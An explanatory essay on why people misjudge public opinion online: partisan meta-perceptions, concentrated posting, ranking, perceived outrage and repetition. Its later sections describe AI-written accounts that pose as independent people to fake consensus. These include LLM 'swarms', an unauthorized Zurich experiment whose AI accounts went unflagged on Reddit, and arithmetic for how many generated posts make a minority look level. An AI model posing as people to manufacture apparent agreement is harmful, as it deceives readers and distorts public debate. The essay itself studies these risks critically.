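People also hold *meta-perceptions*, beliefs about how others see them or their group. *Exaggerated meta-perceptions predict intergroup hostility between American political partisans* (Moore-Berg, Ankori-Karlinsky and colleagues, 2020) studied these in a representative sample of 1,056 Americans and a second sample of 2,707 followed over time. Participants rated how much they liked members of the other party and how "evolved" and "civilized" they considered those members. They then estimated how the average member of the other party would rate members of the participants' own party. Members of the two parties disliked and dehumanised each other about equally, but each side thought the other's hostility was about twice as strong as it was. Strong liberals and strong conservatives exaggerated the most.

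Hedging can't easily explain why people overestimate how much the other party dislikes them. In the 2026 survey, Democrats rated their warmth toward Republicans at 23 out of 100 on average, and Republicans rated theirs toward Democrats at 36. If feelings were similarly cold in 2020, people who hedged toward the middle of the scale would have underestimated the other party's dislike.

One of Moore-Berg's policy questions provides a clearer test. Behavioral Scientist's *The Divide Between Political Parties Feels Big*, an article by members of the research team, reports that participants rated how open US borders should be, from 0 (completely closed) to 100 (completely open). Republicans averaged 25 and Democrats 61, but both parties thought the difference was about twice as large. Because the two averages are on opposite sides of the midpoint, hedged or careless guesses would have made the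 difference look smaller.

*Correcting Misperceptions at a Glance* (2025) found that Democrats and Republicans overestimated a typical opponent's support for violence and undemocratic practices on every question. But respondents answered on a slider from 0 to 100, and when actual support is low, uncertainty and inattention both push such answers up. These errors are therefore weaker evidence of a partisan stereotype than the doubled difference on immigration.

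People may expect harsh judgment whenever groups compete. *Inaccurate group meta-perceptions drive negative out-group attributions in competitive contexts* (Lees and Cikara, 2020) reports seven experiments and a survey in which people overestimated how negatively another group would view their own group's behaviour. This happened when the groups competed but not when they cooperated. People also overestimated how harshly members of their own group would judge the behaviour.

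Moore-Berg and her colleagues found that people who thought the other party was more hostile were also more willing to break democratic norms to help their own party, for example through illegal gerrymandering. This link doesn't show which came first, since people who already want to harm their opponents may assume that their opponents want to harm them too.

### Who comes to mind

When a survey asks about "Democrats" or "Republicans", respondents may picture activists rather than ordinary voters. *(Mis-)Estimating Affective Polarization* (Druckman, Klar and colleagues, 2020) tested this with a 2019 online survey of about 4,000 Americans. The survey randomly varied how it described the party members respondents rated. Some respondents saw only the party's name, while others rated, for example, "conservative Republicans who frequently talk about politics" or moderates who rarely do.

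On a scale from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm), partisans gave an average of 32 to opponents who were ideological and often talked about politics, 47 to moderate opponents who occasionally did, and 56 to moderate opponents who rarely did. When the question gave only the party's name, ratings were close to those for ideological opponents who often talked about politics. Standard surveys therefore seem to overstate how much people dislike the other party's typical voter. How often someone talked about politics affected ratings more than their ideology did, and people also preferred members of their own party who rarely talked about it.

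Druckman and colleagues also asked 550 respondents to describe the typical member of each party. Forty-nine percent described the typical opponent as both ideological and a frequent talker, while only 14 percent of partisans fit that description. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because if everyone had known the truth, nobody would have chosen a description that doesn't fit the typical partisan. Better evidence of a mistake is that only 22 percent described the typical opponent as a moderate, although 51 percent of partisans were moderates.

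Many exaggerated beliefs about opponents may come from picturing activists, but they are still inaccurate. More in Common asked about each party's "voters", and Moore-Berg's team asked about its average member, so anyone who answered with an activist in mind was making the mistake the surveys were trying to measure. This explanation suggests that people make the mistake more when a question gives them little information about the people they are judging. Carlson and Hill described individual voters and found a small average error in guesses about how they voted, which fits this idea, though vote choice may simply be easier to judge than opinions.

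## How a few active accounts come to look like the public

Many people picture activists as their typical political opponents, and those activists probably also post about politics more than most people do. Each of three things can make a small group look large on social media: how often its members post, which posts the platform's software shows readers, and how readers estimate from those posts how many people hold a view.

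### Who writes the posts

Suppose a group makes up a share m of the accounts on a platform. Its members post r times as often as other people on average, and the ranking software shows each of their posts to k times as many readers. The group's share of what readers see is

share seen = m·r·k / (m·r·k + 1 − m)

In a town forum with 100 members, for example, 10 people might want to close a street to cars and 90 might want to keep it open. If each of the 10 posts six times a week and everyone else posts once, the 10 write 60 of the 150 posts, or 40 percent. If the software also shows each of their posts to twice as many readers as other posts, they account for 57 percent of the posts people see, and they look like a majority even though 90 members still disagree with them.

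Reddit, a large discussion site, provides real figures. Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, cite an 18-month study in which 3.1 percent of active accounts posted at least one severely toxic comment. These accounts wrote 33.3 percent of all comments, toxic or not. Solving the formula for r, with k set to 1, gives

r = (0.333 / 0.667) / (0.031 / 0.969) ≈ 16

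The toxic accounts wrote more than 559 million comments, or about one a day each, compared with one every two weeks for other active accounts.

Part of this difference comes from how the toxic group is defined. A single severely toxic comment in 18 months puts an account in the group, and people who write more have more chances to write one. If every comment had the same one-in-a-thousand chance of being severely toxic, someone who wrote 10 comments would have a 1 percent chance of being in the group, and someone who wrote 1,000 would have a 63 percent chance. Some of these accounts may belong to heavy users who wrote only one such comment.

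Political posting is even more concentrated. According to the University of Bath's *The (not so) funhouse mirror factory* (2026), 10 percent of users produce over 90 percent of political content online. At 90 percent, the average user in that tenth posts 81 times as much as the average user outside it. This distorts the apparent balance of opinion only when the active tenth's views differ from everyone else's. Suppose 20 percent of all users oppose a policy, but half of the most active tenth do. If that tenth writes 90 percent of the posts, about 47 percent of posts will oppose the policy.

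### What ranking adds

If ranking software showed each comment by Reddit's toxic accounts to twice as many readers as other comments, about half of the comments people see would come from these accounts, up from a third. The doubling is an assumption, because the figures cover who wrote the comments, not how many people saw them.

There are reasons to expect k to be above 1 for angry posts. *Amplification of emotion on social media* (Goldenberg and Willer, 2023) describes research in which ranking algorithms promoted strongly emotional posts, which can feed a cycle of more emotional posting. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli et al., 2025) compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm picked for users with the posts they would have seen in chronological order. The algorithm's picks were angrier and more hostile to political opponents,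 and users said these posts made them feel worse about the other side. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm chose for them.

However, ranking may also reduce the amount of political content people see. During the 2020 US election campaign, Andrew Guess and colleagues switched some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. These users saw more political content, and those on Facebook saw less content that was uncivil. Their political attitudes did not measurably change.

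A later experiment did find an effect on attitudes. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reordered the feeds of X (formerly Twitter) users for ten days during the 2024 campaign, moving posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down. This changed how warmly people felt about the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. The results may differ because the Facebook experiment replaced the whole ranking, while this one moved only the most hostile posts. Both mainly measured people's own attitudes and feelings, so they provide little evidence of how ranking affects guesses about what others think.

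### Guessing how many people are toxic

Lee and colleagues did ask for such guesses. They told 295 Americans about the Reddit study and explained that a comment counted as toxic only if software predicted that nine in ten people would find it hateful, aggressive and disrespectful. They then asked them to guess what share of active accounts had posted a toxic comment. The mean guess was 38 percent and the median was 30 percent, but the actual share was 3.1 percent.

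Guesses about Facebook were also far too high. Participants thought 47 percent of users had shared false news, but the study they had read about found that 8.5 percent had. They thought 37 percent had shared ten or more false articles, when fewer than 0.5 percent had.

Participants also guessed that Reddit's toxic accounts wrote 38 percent of all comments, close to the actual 33 percent. Lee and colleagues suggest that people notice roughly the right amount of toxic content but attribute it to too many people. The evidence for this is weak, because the 33 percent includes the harmless comments these accounts wrote, so nobody could have learned the figure by noticing toxic ones. The average guesses for the share of accounts and the share of comments were also almost identical (38.3 and 38.1 percent), as they would be if participants assumed that toxic accounts post about as often as others.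 Their guess about comments may therefore have been close only because they overestimated the share of toxic accounts. Some participants did expect toxic accounts to post more, since the ratio between each person's two guesses averaged 2.6, but the actual ratio was about 11.

Lee and colleagues found no significant link between people's accuracy and the time they spent on Reddit or on social media in general. If people got these ideas from their feeds, those who spent more time on Reddit might make different errors from those who rarely used it. News coverage of online abuse, which Lee and colleagues mention as a possible cause, could have given both groups the same impression.

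The size of the error depends heavily on how a toxic account is defined. The researchers compared the average guess across their three studies, 41.5 percent, with the share of accounts that would count as toxic under looser definitions. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the earlier rescaling formula to each actual share.

| Share of people who would find the comment toxic (%) | Accounts with at least one such comment (%) | Gap between mean guess and actual share (points) | Hedging toward 50%, γ = 0.3 (%) |
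|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 3.1 | 38.4 | 26 |
| 80 | 13.9 | 27.6 | 37 |
| 70 | 20.6 | 20.9 | 40 |
| 60 | 29.4 | 12.1 | 43 |
| 50 | 33.1 | 8.4 | 45 |

The mean guess is 15 points higher than hedging would produce under the strictest definition, but only about 5 points higher under the next strictest. A participant who pictured slightly milder comments than the strictest definition required could therefore have made the typical guess through hedging.

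A second study, with 185 people, tested whether participants understood the definition of a severely toxic comment. They saw 20 real comments, half of which the software had classed as severely toxic, and judged which ones fit the definition. Their performance was equivalent to about 89 percent correct for someone with no leaning toward either answer. Yet they guessed that 45 percent of accounts had posted a severely toxic comment, and all but eight people overestimated the share. A simple misunderstanding of the definition is therefore unlikely. But it is easier to recognize a severely toxic comment among others than to keep the same strict standard in mind while thinking about millions of accounts.

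In the third study, Lee and colleagues randomly assigned 611 people either to guess the Reddit figure and then read the correct one, along with similar findings from other research, or to read about the history of Reddit. Those who read the correct figure felt more positive and saw less moral decline in their fellow citizens. They were also less likely to underestimate how many other Americans shared their wish for less harmful content online. But they were not less cynical about people in general or more trusting.

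These effects are hard to attribute to the corrected number alone. Participants also read that scientists had found a general trend in which most people never share toxic content. Any good news about other people might lift someone's mood more than a history of Reddit would. The result for moral decline had a p-value of 0.02, which is not very strong evidence in a study with five outcomes. Participants answered right after reading, so it isn't clear whether any of the effects lasted.

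### Reading more anger than writers felt

Readers can also misjudge the people behind individual posts. For *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (2023), Brady, Luo and colleagues messaged people who had posted political tweets and asked how outraged they had felt while writing them. Other participants read the tweets and guessed how outraged the writers had felt. PsyPost's *People systematically overperceive the level of moral outrage expressed in political tweets* (2023) reports that the researchers contacted writers within 15 minutes of posting and that 333 writers and 650 readers took part. Readers thought the writers were more outraged than the writers said they were. The error was larger among readers who used social media more to learn about politics.

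Hedging toward the middle of the scale probably doesn't explain this. Writers of outraged tweets were presumably not very happy, so hedging should have made readers overestimate their happiness too, and readers didn't. Some writers may instead have played down their anger when a researcher asked about it, or sounded angrier in their tweets than they felt. Goldenberg and Willer cite research in which people express extra anger online to show loyalty to their group or to influence others. A reader who took such a post at face value would overestimate the writer's anger without being biased. Northwestern University's *People online might not be as outraged as you think* (2023) points out that written posts also lack the cues of in-person conversation.

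The researchers then built two kinds of feed, one from tweets whose readers had greatly overestimated the writer's outrage and one from tweets where the error was small. People who saw the first kind thought the whole network was more outraged, which is not surprising because earlier readers had already found those tweets angrier. More interestingly, the same people also saw the network as more ideologically extreme and more hostile to the other side, and thought its members would find outrage more acceptable. According to Silver's 2023 slides on the study, people in both groups still judged outraged tweets less appropriate than neutral ones, though the difference was smaller among those who saw the first kind of feed.

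Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, found that a data-processing error had duplicated some observations in the first three of the original paper's five studies. The results held after Carriere corrected the error.

In the review *Inside the funhouse mirror factory* (2024), Robertson, del Rosario and Van Bavel argue that the norms people see on social media tend to be more extreme than those elsewhere. If a few people post most of the content and readers also overestimate how angry it is, both distort readers' impression of the public. People may then copy what they think is normal. Goldenberg and Willer describe emotions spreading this way, as people adjust their own reactions to what they think others feel. They also cite evidence that people prefer to connect with users who express stronger outrage. People who connect with such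 users will see more outrage even if no algorithm ranks their feeds.

### One person who says it three times

To judge how common an opinion is from a set of posts, a reader should count people rather than messages. Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007), in *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, tested whether people do this. They told 177 students about a focus group of New Jersey homeowners discussing whether to preserve open land. Students who read one supportive comment by a man named Jim estimated, on average, that 56.9 percent of the state's homeowners supported preservation. The average estimate was 66.0 percent among students who read three supportive comments by Jim, and 72.2 percent among those who read the same three comments from three different people.

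In experiments by Weaver and colleagues, three people expressing an opinion raised estimates of how common it was by 15.3 points over a single comment. One person repeating the opinion raised them by 9.1 points, or about 60 percent as much. Weaver and colleagues write that the one person had on average 90 percent of the effect of three, but that figure is misleading because it compares the raw estimates. By the same measure, a single comment would have 79 percent of the effect of three people.

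Some of that increase could be reasonable. The students had read that the comments were a random selection from the discussion, so three supportive comments suggested that few people had argued the other side. The next experiment ruled out this explanation. Its 305 participants read an email from a member of a fictional Belgian party who wanted the party to take a more moderate position on reproductive rights. Some saw the email three times on the page, as if the software had copied it by mistake, and estimated that 44.2 percent of party members agreed with the writer. Those who saw it once estimated 38.3 percent. The difference remained among participants who knew that the three emails were copies.

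Weaver and colleagues think that repetition makes an opinion feel familiar, and that people take this feeling as a sign that they have heard the opinion from many others. In another experiment, students who had read three comments by the same person were faster to recognize words related to the comments, such as "tree" and "nature", than students who had read one. Students who were faster also gave higher estimates of support for the opinion. But recognition speed accounted for only a small part of the effect of repetition, so familiarity is probably not the whole explanation.

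Repetition misleads people less when they already know something about the group, at least at first. In an experiment with 110 Harvard students, repetition raised estimates of support for a moderate position on abortion in the fictional Belgian party from 42.7 to 62.8 percent. It had no significant effect on estimates for the Republican Party, whose position the students knew. But this protection may not last. In another experiment, Princeton students read one student's repeated arguments for adding professional schools to the university, which they knew their fellow students opposed. Repetition didn't affect the estimates of students who answered immediately. Among those who first spent about five minutes reading an unrelated article, it raised estimates of support by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. The delayed condition is closer to ordinary use of social media, where people usually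 scroll past a post and form an impression of public opinion much later.

### Many posts from one source

Different people may also repeat a claim they all got from the same source. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) studied whether readers take this into account. They call such agreement "false consensus", a term also used for the unrelated tendency to think one's own views are common. In their first experiment, 240 Americans read articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read four positive articles that each cited a different expert, and another read four positive articles that all cited the same expert. Both groups also read one negative article. A third group read only one positive and one negative article.

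Compared with the third group, participants were 15 points more confident on a 100-point scale that the economy would improve when four experts agreed, and 13 points more confident when four articles cited one expert. Most participants could identify the experts afterwards, so they had not overlooked the repetition. In a later experiment, half of the participants said beforehand that articles with separate sources would be more believable, but even they did not give the separate sources significantly more weight.

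This does not prove that readers treat the two kinds of agreement as equal. With 80 people in each group, the 2-point difference has a standard error of about 3 points, so the true difference could easily be as large as 7 or 8 points. Readers could also have thought that an expert quoted by four journalists must be unusually good.

People discounted repeated testimony much more when the question was whether a bear had appeared on a school campus than when the sources were economists. Several witnesses to the bear raised confidence by 23 points, while several articles citing one witness raised it by 4. Four people who saw a bear are obviously better evidence than one, but the advantage of four economists over one is less obvious because they may all be working from the same statistics.

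People also seem to notice a single source more as its claims accumulate. Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, showed participants mock X posts from news outlets about genetically modified crops. Participants first read one post on each side, then nine more in favour, in batches of three. The posts cited either a different expert each time or the same one. After the first batch, confidence that the crops were a good idea rose about equally in both groups. It then kept rising for people who read about new experts but levelled off for those who read about the same one. A second experiment, with posts against the crops, gave the same pattern.

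The study's conditions made it easier to notice who said what, because the posts were all about one topic and the researchers excluded about one participant in ten, mostly people whose answers to memory questions suggested that they had not followed this. Connor Desai and colleagues also describe earlier work in which people gave more weight to independent sources only when researchers strongly emphasized that independence. In another study they describe, just 23 percent of participants consistently preferred independent sources.

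Pillai and Fazio (2024), in *Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One*, mixed repeated headlines with unrelated ones, which is closer to an ordinary feed. In their third experiment, 227 people saw some headlines three times from the same person and others in three different wordings from three people, then estimated what percentage of social media users would believe each headline. The average estimate was 56.2 percent for headlines they had not seen before, 60.0 percent for those one person had repeated, and 59.9 percent for those three people had shared.

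Participants had a poor memory of who had shared what. On average, they said 1.84 people had shared a headline when one person had, and 2.11 when three had. Only 11.5 percent suggested that people had shared the headlines because they believed them or thought they were accurate. That could be a good reason not to take three sharers as a sign of wide belief, but it can't explain why repetition by one person raised the estimates. The increase was small, at about 4 points, and three exposures are far fewer than a popular claim can get online.

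*Misinformation Distorts Perceived Social Consensus, and Interventions Help Correct It* reports similar effects for false claims in experiments with 6,273 Americans. Seeing a false claim made people think that others believed it, an effect as large as the one on their own belief. Participants overestimated how many people believed false claims, but not how many believed true ones. Hedging guesses toward 50% would produce this pattern if few people believed the false claims and about half believed the true ones, so it doesn't necessarily mean that people have a special tendency to think others are gullible.

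### How many independent voices a feed contains

Statisticians have a standard formula for how much information related observations carry. Suppose that each of n posts is an equally noisy sign of what the public thinks, and that any two of them have a correlation of ρ (rho). A correlation of 0 means that the posts are independent, and 1 means that they are effectively copies. The variance of their average is then

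variance = (σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where σ² is the variance of a single post. For fully independent posts, the variance would be σ² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent voices:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 posts and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of independent posts is 1,000 / 100.9, or about 10. Such a small correlation has this large an effect because it applies to all 499,500 pairs of posts. Ten people posting the same thing 100 times each, for example, would produce almost exactly this correlation.

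| Correlation between posts | 10 posts | 100 posts | 1,000 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

However many posts there are, they count for at most 1/ρ independent voices, where ρ is the correlation between posts. At a correlation of 0.1, that limit is 10, and going from 100 posts to 1,000 adds less than one voice. If opinion is evenly divided, 1,000 independent voices would usually put a reader within about 3 points of the truth, but 10 would only put them within about 31. A reader who treats 1,000 correlated posts as 1,000 independent voices will be far too confident.

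The formula may also explain why people discounted the repeated bear sighting but not the repeated economist. Four witnesses who each saw a bear are close to four independent sources, so replacing them with one witness loses a lot of evidence. If four economists rely on much of the same data and their forecasts have a correlation of 0.5, they amount to only 1.6 independent sources, so replacing them with one loses little. This makes it more reasonable to treat four articles quoting one economist like four articles quoting different economists, but it doesn't justify becoming more confident because four articles quote the same person.

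Counting independent voices also can't correct for differences between the people who post and the public. A thousand independent posts from the most active tenth of users would give a precise estimate of what that tenth thinks, but the public could think something very different. Anyone who controls many accounts, including accounts that AI writes for, can also add hundreds of posts without adding any independent voices.

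## Generated accounts and posts that pass for public opinion

A *generated participant* is an account, commenter or survey respondent that passes for an independent person but whose contributions are written by AI. If enough of them back one view, they can create a *synthetic consensus*, an appearance of wide agreement with few or no real people behind it.

Suppose 1,000 people each comment once on a proposal, and 30 percent of them hold view A. Someone then adds 50 generated accounts that each post ten comments in favour of A. Comments for A rise from 300 out of 1,000 to 800 out of 1,500, an apparent share of 53 percent, though nobody has changed their mind. A reader who counted accounts instead of comments would find 350 out of 1,050 for A, or 33 percent, which is much closer to the true 30 percent. But if the same person spread the 500 generated comments over 500 accounts, A would have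 53 percent by either count.

If p is the share of real posts that support A, and g is the fraction of all posts that are generated, all of them for A, then

apparent share = p × (1 − g) + g

In the example, g is one-third. To bring A level with everyone else, an operator needs N × (1 − 2p) generated posts, where N is the number of real ones. That is 400 posts in the example, 40 in a local forum with 100 comments, and 400,000 on a platform with a million, so flooding a small forum takes far fewer posts. This assumes readers see a random sample of the posts. Ranking software that favoured the generated ones would lower the number needed.

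### What language models change

Organisations faked public support, or *astroturfed*, long before AI. They could pay people to pose as supporters, which was slow and expensive, or use simple bots to post the same message from many accounts, which was easy to spot. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on text and can write posts and comments, remove much of this trade-off. They can word every comment differently at little cost, keep up a character with a history and opinions, and reply to what someone has just said.

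Readers are unlikely to recognize generated posts from the text alone. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people told AI text from human text with 50 to 52 percent accuracy, hardly better than chance. In *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations* (Cirulli, Cimini and Palermo, 2025), GPT-4 impersonated partisan Reddit users from the time of the 2016 US election. People who inspected its comments could not tell them from real ones, though a statistical comparison of their meaning could. GPT-4 also produced agreement more easily than dissent, so a crowd of generated participants may be less varied than it looks.

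Generated posts may sway readers as much by seeming to come from many people as by their wording. In experiments by Weaver and colleagues, three people expressing the same opinion swayed readers more than one person repeating it, but Pillai and Fazio's experiments did not show this difference.

This could lead to malicious AI *swarms*, which 22 researchers described in *Science* in January 2026. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) defines a swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that meets five conditions. The agents have persistent identities and memories, coordinate toward shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time to engagement and to how people and platforms respond, need little human oversight, and can operate across platforms. Older botnets, by contrast, follow rigid scripts and schedules. *Automated Disinformation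 and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) treats swarm-like behaviour as a matter of degree, since people may still edit the messages or set the strategy.

Schroeder and colleagues argue that a swarm could plant the same story in communities that otherwise have little in common, so that agreement seems to cross political lines. It could also "like" posts to make them look popular. According to the researchers, citizens follow the norms of their peers more than the evidence, so they would adjust their views and might spread the message themselves. The Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy* describes the main danger as the illusion that "everyone is saying this", which can work even when people dispute the individual claims.

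Schroeder and colleagues call these harms "conditional claims". They expect the harms mainly where ranking, advertising and moderation reward coordinated messages of unclear origin, and they think a move to smaller communities or verified news outlets could lessen them. They present a more limited set of activities as already documented: deepfakes (realistic fabricated recordings) in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, fabricated news outlets, and a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda, which copies articles across hundreds of rarely visited websites, apparently so that AI companies will collect them as training data. They do not present any of these as a swarm that meets all five conditions.

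### Experiments with fake comments and AI participants

Few experiments have measured how fake comments affect what people think the majority believes, and the most direct ones did not involve LLMs. The University of Passau's *New article published* summarises a study by Zerback and Töpfl in which readers saw forged comments beneath online news items about the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal, the use of toxic gas in Syria, and interference in the 2016 US election. Just a few such comments shifted readers' perceptions of public opinion in the intended direction. Warning readers in advance gave only limited protection. In *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation*, Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle (2021) showed pro-Russian comments of this kind to 2,353 people and reported that the comments also swayed participants' own opinions.

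Genuine-looking comments have a similar effect when actual opinion on a subject is well known. PsyPost's *Comment threads can influence climate change attitudes by altering perceived consensus* describes an experiment in which nearly 400 people read a blog post followed by ten comments that either all accepted or all rejected human-caused climate change. When the comments supported the post, people saw more agreement and were more likely to back its argument, whatever the post said. Only careful readers seemed to change their beliefs about the climate.

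These results probably carry over to AI, because readers can hardly tell whether a person or an AI wrote a comment. If so, a generated comment misleads people about as much as a fake one written by a person, but AI lets someone produce more of them for the same money. Ten unanimous comments are an extreme case, though, and in most real discussions readers also see people who disagree. In October 2026, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* still listed perceived consensus among the outcomes that researchers should test.

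*An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest test with an LLM, a small experiment. The researchers arranged 25 positions in a grid and gave each a statement on whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease. Participants saw the statements at neighbouring positions, chose the one that "this group would most likely agree with", and reworded it for the next round. One grid had only human participants, while in another half were AI agents and the researchers did not tell people which statements came from AI. After eight rounds, no statements denying the harm remained in the mixed grid, while the all-human grid kept the widest range of opinions.

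If the difference is real, it is a side effect of the agents' presence, since they had no instructions to push a view. But it may be chance, because the researchers ran the mixed grid and the human grid only once each. On their measure of how far opinions varied, the mixed grid ended at 0.20 and the human grid at 0.45. They ran a version with only AI agents 21 times, and the effect size they report for those runs implies a standard deviation of about 0.3. If grids with people in them vary as much, a difference of 0.25 between two single runs is very weak evidence of an effect.

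Other experiments, though not on political questions, show that AI agents can shape what a group settles on. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, had people and agents describe the same ambiguous shape to random partners for 40 rounds. When one participant in eight was an agent, the group agreed more closely than all-human groups did, and its descriptions were in the humans' style. When a third or half were agents, agreement was 23 and 14.5 percent weaker, respectively. When three-quarters were agents, agreement was strong again, but the group described triangles and squares, while all-human and mostly human groups tended to describe things like a sitting rabbit. Agents influenced wording at a smaller share of the group than they influenced meaning. When they made up a third of the group, they already contributed 61 percent of the words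 in the final descriptions.

In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026), 127 people chatted with three AI agents about one factual claim and one question of values, such as a policy preference. When all three agents opposed the participant throughout, opinions on the factual claim changed faster and further than when the agents disagreed with one another. On questions of values, the differences were smaller and less consistent. Some participants who found the agents repetitive or scripted suspected coordinated pressure and held to their original view more firmly. The participants knew they were talking to AI, and *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) points out that the number of AI agents who agree is not evidence of accuracy, since anyone can set up several from the same data. People who thought the agents were human would have had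 more reason to be swayed by their agreement.

Large numbers of generated posts might also change who speaks. *Human-Agent Interaction in Synthetic Social Networks* (2025) had 122 people spend ten minutes on a simulated platform where 30 generated accounts discussed universal basic income. Participants wrote an average of 0.77 comments when the accounts were moderate and 0.28 when they were polarised. If generated posts led half of the 700 people in the earlier example who don't hold view A to stay silent, A's apparent share would rise from 53 to 70 percent. But the experiment tested the effect of the discussion's tone, and most participants held moderate views, so it doesn't show how people react to being outnumbered.

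The one large test in a real forum took place without its members' knowledge. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich used dozens of accounts to post AI-written replies in r/changemyview, a Reddit community for debate (Willison, *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*). Dataconomy reports that replies tailored to the individual changed the recipient's mind 18 percent of the time and that no member flagged the accounts. People go to this forum to have their views challenged, so the rate would probably be lower elsewhere. The experiment is evidence that generated participants can go unnoticed for months, but the team did not set out to measure whether they distort anyone's idea of what most people think.

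### How many bots it takes in a simulation

Researchers can freely vary the number of bots in computer models, and the results differ widely. Ross, Pilz and colleagues (2019) based their model in *Are social bots a real threat?* on the spiral of silence. In a highly polarised network, bots that made up 2 to 4 percent of participants were enough to tip the climate of opinion in two out of three cases. The model overstates the influence of a few bots if its simulated people fall silent more readily than real people seem to.

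He and colleagues needed far more agents to produce an effect. They used LLMs to simulate 200 Reddit users, based on the histories of real users, and added agents that always argued against the majority view on abortion. Five or 20 agents made no detectable difference, but 40 did, or about 17 percent of all participants. The effect also varied by topic. With 80 agents, the share who opposed the majority's position rose by 12.5 percentage points on abortion, 33.2 on capitalism and 0.5 on feminism. He and colleagues suggest that a strong consensus resists pressure, but their figures don't fit this well, because without the added agents the majority was larger on capitalism (89 percent) than on feminism (80 percent).

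The agents' visibility mattered more than their number. In a smaller population of 50 simulated people, a single agent whose posts everyone saw raised the opposing share from 10 to 43 percent. The effect of 80 agents nearly disappeared when they posted only at every eighth step. Agents that left early had little lasting effect, but those that stayed for 30 of the 50 steps caused a shift that lasted after they left. The number of fake accounts is therefore a poor guide to their influence, which also depends on how many people see their posts and for how long.

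The exact thresholds probably do not apply to people, because LLMs simulate people poorly. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared 391 people with LLM versions of the same individuals. After the people read three messages from peers on topics such as weight-loss drugs, their opinions as a group hardly changed, and the LLMs reproduced this pattern poorly. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reran earlier simulations of LLM societies and found that the convergence of beliefs in one of them mostly disappeared under stricter controls. In *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026), spreading the same number of messages over many sources gave no reliable advantage over using few. This would be reassuring if it also held for people, but the simulation did not include any people.

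### How much of what people read is AI text

AI text is common in long posts and rare in replies. Pangram, which makes AI-detection software, recorded what users of its browser extension saw on five platforms in 2026. 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* reports that 41 percent of the long posts on LinkedIn were probably AI-generated, as were about a third of those on X and a tenth of those on Reddit. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* reports that the share across the platforms was one in four for posts of more than 250 words. But PPC Land's *LinkedIn carries 62% of flagged AI content, Pangram data shows* reports that people wrote 98.1 percent of Reddit replies, which made up most of the Reddit text in the data. People who install an AI detector may browse differently from everyone else, so other users may see different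 amounts of AI text.

Political discussion had even less AI text a few years ago. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, examined nine million long comments from 51 Reddit communities between 2022 and 2024. AI text peaked at nearly 9 percent in one community in one month, but discussion communities had the least, with r/politics never above 1.28 percent. The researchers counted only comments that their software was almost certain were AI-written, so they will have missed some. AI comments received about as many votes as human ones, which suggests that voting did not make them less visible. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found that machine-written comments did not increase faster in communities where people seek information than in others.

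The table applies the earlier formula to these figures to show how popular view A would look if 30 percent of real posts and every AI text supported it.

| What people read | AI text (%) | A's apparent share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Long comments on r/politics, highest month | 1.3 | 31 |
| Reddit replies, 2026 | 1.9 | 31 |
| All posts on X, 2026 | 10.0 | 37 |
| Reddit top-level posts, 2026 | 11.6 | 38 |
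| Long posts on X, 2026 | about 33 | 53 |
| Long posts on LinkedIn, 2026 | 41 | 59 |

The real distortion must be far smaller, because AI texts don't all argue for the same thing and many have nothing to do with politics. Much AI text also comes from real people who use a chatbot to word their own opinions, not from generated participants. A particular thread can still have many generated replies when the average is low. But on the platform-wide figures, Reddit has too few generated replies to make a clear minority look like a majority, even in the worst case.

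AI text makes up a larger share of the web as a whole than of Reddit's replies. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran another Pangram tool on 10,000 webpages they collected in July 2026. One in ten showed clear signs of AI authorship, as did more than a third of those published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The tool also flagged about 1 percent of .com pages from 2021, when the web had hardly any AI text, so readings of 1 or 2 percent may be mostly false alarms.

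Other estimates concern accounts rather than text. *When Nobody Around Is Real* (Yu, Wu and Lan, 2026) cites an estimate that bots produce about 20 percent of social media conversation about global events. That figure covers social bots in general, many of which don't use LLMs or pretend to be human.

### Invented citizens and campaign ads

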